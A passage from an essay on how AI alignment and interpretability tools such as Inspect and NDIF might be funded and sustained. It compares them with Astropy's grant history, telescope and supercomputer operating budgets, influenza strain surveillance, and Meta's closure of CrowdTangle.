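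No project failed that year, though one closed, as its leader had planned from the start. With no failures to examine, the researchers compared old projects, which had already proved durable, with young ones. The two groups looked much alike. Three projects that began in 2002, 2015 and 2019 each recorded about 300 changes during the study, and some of the oldest had no grant of their own.

The absence of failures is a little suspicious. Fewer than half of the GitHub projects in the survival research lasted beyond five years, which implies that at least 13% stop each year. At that rate, about five of the 38 should have stopped during the study. Leaders who volunteer for a year-long study of sustainability probably run healthier projects than most, and half of these projects were already more than five years old. The study is therefore weak evidence about what ends a project. It is better evidence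 against ranking projects by visible activity. Yehudi and colleagues point out that a tool for 200 geophysicists is unlikely to need as much activity as a popular statistics library, and funders should judge specialist alignment tools the same way.

At the end of the study, about 41% of the leaders had active grants and 62% wanted more money. Many found it hard to say how many people their project paid, because colleagues worked on the code while officially employed to do something else.

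### How Astropy found money

Astropy, the library that Eghbal used as an example of a club, shows how far such unofficial support can carry a project. It reads astronomical data files, converts sky positions between coordinate systems, and tracks physical units. *The Astropy Problem* (2016), an article by Demitri Muna and colleagues, claimed that most astronomers were using the library after its first five years and called it "effectively unfunded". Muna and colleagues weren't speaking for the project, but the project's own account, *The Astropy Project* (2018), confirmed that it still received no direct funding for development.

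In 2019 the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave Astropy about $900,000 over three years. NASA followed with about $600,000, also over three years. *The Astropy Project* (Astropy Collaboration, Price-Whelan and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that the project was finding the money difficult to use well. It needed long-term staff but could offer only short contracts, and it needed engineers who understood astronomical software. A single contributor was maintaining the module that reads FITS, a standard file format in astronomy.

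In late 2025, Astropy invited members to bid for a share of at most $250,000 from a NASA grant and limited budgets to one year because of "funding uncertainties" (Robitaille, 2025, *Astropy Cycle 5 Funding Request Call*). In the previous round, it had allowed up to three years and preferred longer projects. Members asked for roughly twice what was available. Price-Whelan (2026), in *Cycle 5 funding wrap-up & closing thoughts*, reported that the project allocated $270,041.50 for 2026, and that one-year budgets had made bids easier to compare but long-term plans harder to propose.

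That is a small sum for software that a whole field depends on. *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024) counted 51 computing packages in the Astropy project in August 2022, so the 2026 funding is about $5,300 per package, and some of it goes to teaching and administration. A full team for Inspect Evals would cost nearly $490,000 a year. Alignment tools are short of money, but they aren't obviously neglected compared with other research software.

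Astropy gets by on so little because observatories lend it staff. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates the James Webb Space Telescope, has contributed code since the project began because Webb's data-processing software depends on Astropy. One developer from the Cherenkov Telescope Array, a gamma-ray observatory, and two from a related package together contributed 107 accepted changes. In 2022, the Astropy Collaboration estimated that volunteers filled about half of the project's named roles and people with institutional support filled the other half. It worried that engineers employed elsewhere could leave with little notice.

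The closest equivalent among alignment tools is UK AISI's support for Inspect. This support can last longer than a grant, but it depends on one institution's needs. The Webb telescope will need Astropy for as long as it operates, whereas an evaluation institute could switch to a better framework next year.

### How telescopes and supercomputers stay open

The funder of a telescope knows from the start that somebody will have to pay to run it. NASA put its share of Webb's cost at about $9.7 billion, including $861 million for the first five years of operation. The operating money comes to $172 million a year, over 600 times what Astropy allocated for 2026. It pays for people who schedule observations, calibrate instruments, maintain the data archive and help astronomers use it.

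Once a facility is running, its upkeep becomes a line in an annual budget. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* lists 2026 funding for three Earth-observing satellites that NASA launched between 1999 and 2004: $11.4 million for Terra, $11.0 million for Aqua and $8.3 million for Aura. The White House had proposed cancelling all three. Academic software has no comparable budget line, and a grant committee would probably reject an application to keep a 27-year-old program working exactly as before.

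NASA holds senior reviews to consider whether working missions should keep their funding. Astronomy's *This graphic shows what’s at stake in the proposed 2026 NASA budget* reported that dozens of missions were due for one in 2026. A similar review would suit alignment tools, because somebody also has to decide when to redesign or close them.

Facilities have to ration access as well. Astronomers anywhere may apply to use Webb, and panels of other astronomers rank the proposals without seeing the applicants' names. In the round that closed in October 2024, applicants asked for about 78,000 hours, roughly nine times what was available. The institute's director can set aside up to a tenth of the time for unexpected events, such as a nearby supernova. NSF allocates time on its supercomputers through a programme called ACCESS. These include Delta, the machine that NDIF uses. Researchers who need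 a little time submit a short description of their project, while the largest requests go to a panel that meets twice a year.

Facility budgets are steadier than research grants but not safe. For 2027, the White House has proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% and NSF's by 55% (American Astronomical Society [AAS], 2026). The year before, it proposed a 57% cut to NSF, according to Science News' *America risks losing its role as a space science pioneer*. Money that Congress has approved can also arrive late. *Policy Update (11 March 2026)* (Hamill, 2026) describes a White House instruction that barred NASA from spending on certain programmes until it submitted a detailed plan.

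### What a hosted model shares with a telescope

NDIF has limited computing time to share among its users, needs staff to respond when a machine fails, and stops working if its funding ends. In these respects it is closer to a telescope than to the NNsight library, although the same team works on both NDIF and NNsight.

A hosted service can show funders how many people use it more easily than a downloadable library can. Anybody can download open code without saying why, so a library's maintainer has to guess at its use from downloads and GitHub stars. The Ithaka S+R participants named finding out who uses a program as one of their five main challenges. NDIF issues keys, so its staff can count the researchers who ran experiments in a given month. A telescope's managers can present similar evidence to their funder.

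The comparison is weaker for equipment. Running the James Webb Space Telescope costs about 2% of its development cost each year. If a GPU server lasts five years, replacing it costs 20% of its purchase price each year, excluding electricity and staff. A funder used to telescopes might build a good computing service for AI research and then badly underestimate the cost of keeping it current.

Telescope committees are also slow. Webb's applicants in October 2024 were competing for time that began the following July. In AI research, a nine-month wait could leave a researcher studying a model that others have moved on from. NDIF's practice of accepting short jobs from anyone eligible suits the field better, at least while it has spare capacity. If demand grows, NDIF could reserve some capacity for newly released models, as telescope directors reserve some observing time.

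NDIF also relies on NSF for both its own grant and the supercomputer it runs on, so a deep cut at NSF could take away its staff and its machines at the same time.

### The five premises in four settings

The table shows how well the premises of the borrowed argument fit each of the four kinds of project. It describes typical cases, and individual projects vary a good deal.

| Premise | Widely used infrastructure software | Academic research software | Shared facilities | Alignment tools |
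|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many users | Yes, often millions | Usually a few specialists | Many applicants for limited time | Few, mostly specialists |
| Lasting value | Often decades | Many years for shared libraries, little for code behind one paper | Often decades, with periodic reviews | Years for frameworks, often less for tests |
| Anyone can run it | Yes | Usually | No, committees ration time | On small models, yes; on large or closed ones, often no |
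| Safe to publish | Yes | Nearly always, though some data must stay private | Yes, for most results | Frameworks yes, some tests no |
| Many companies can pay | Yes | No, grants and borrowed staff time | No, mostly governments | A few rich ones, whose models the tools test |

Alignment tools differ from infrastructure software on every point compared. They most resemble research software in their small audiences and dependence on grants, and shared facilities in their need for expensive machines. Funders who treat alignment tools as one category will probably misjudge what some of them need, because a library needs a few salaries and a hosted service needs an operating budget.

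Research software offers a partial precedent for private tests. Yehudi and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that data should be as open as possible and as restricted as necessary. For example, the RSPB, a British bird charity, doesn't publish where a rare species breeds. Scientists with restricted data can still publish their code with synthetic data, invented records in the same format, so that outsiders can run it. Evaluators could similarly publish harmless dummy tasks with each private test. Volunteers could then repair the software around the private tasks, though not the tasks themselves.

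### A subject that changes and has an owner

AI models change more quickly than either comparison would lead a funder to expect. Data Central, an Australian archive, uses Astropy to process telescope observations that go back to 1974. An astronomer who doubts one of those results can usually observe the same object again, but an alignment researcher can't repeat an experiment on GPT-4 once OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

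Influenza research is a closer comparison in this respect because the virus keeps changing. The World Health Organization brings experts together twice a year to recommend strains for the next vaccine, and national laboratories collect samples all year. Governments pay these laboratories to keep up with the virus, and an out-of-date strain list isn't usually seen as a sign of poor maintenance. The same reasoning would support a standing budget for adding new models to an interpretability library or writing harder tests.

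Ownership is the harder problem for this comparison. An AI company controls access to its models, and research on them may embarrass it. If the company also pays for the research tool, it has influence over both the tool and the models being studied. Galaxies, by contrast, have no owner who can object to what astronomers publish, and a supercomputing centre has little stake in whether a simulation's results are favourable.

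Journalists and academics used a tool called CrowdTangle to see which social media posts were spreading. Meta, which owns Facebook, bought it in 2016, and their findings sometimes made the company uncomfortable. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and directed researchers to a replacement with stricter access rules. More money for maintainers would not have kept CrowdTangle open, because Meta owned the data.

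AI companies have been more open than this in some ways. Several release open-weight models, and some let UK AISI test models before release. But this openness is voluntary, and a company can end it with its next model. Social media researchers have begun to get firmer access. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to share data with researchers approved by national regulators, and the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint outside experts to help. That power is for the Commission's own investigations, and interpretability researchers can't invoke it for their own work.
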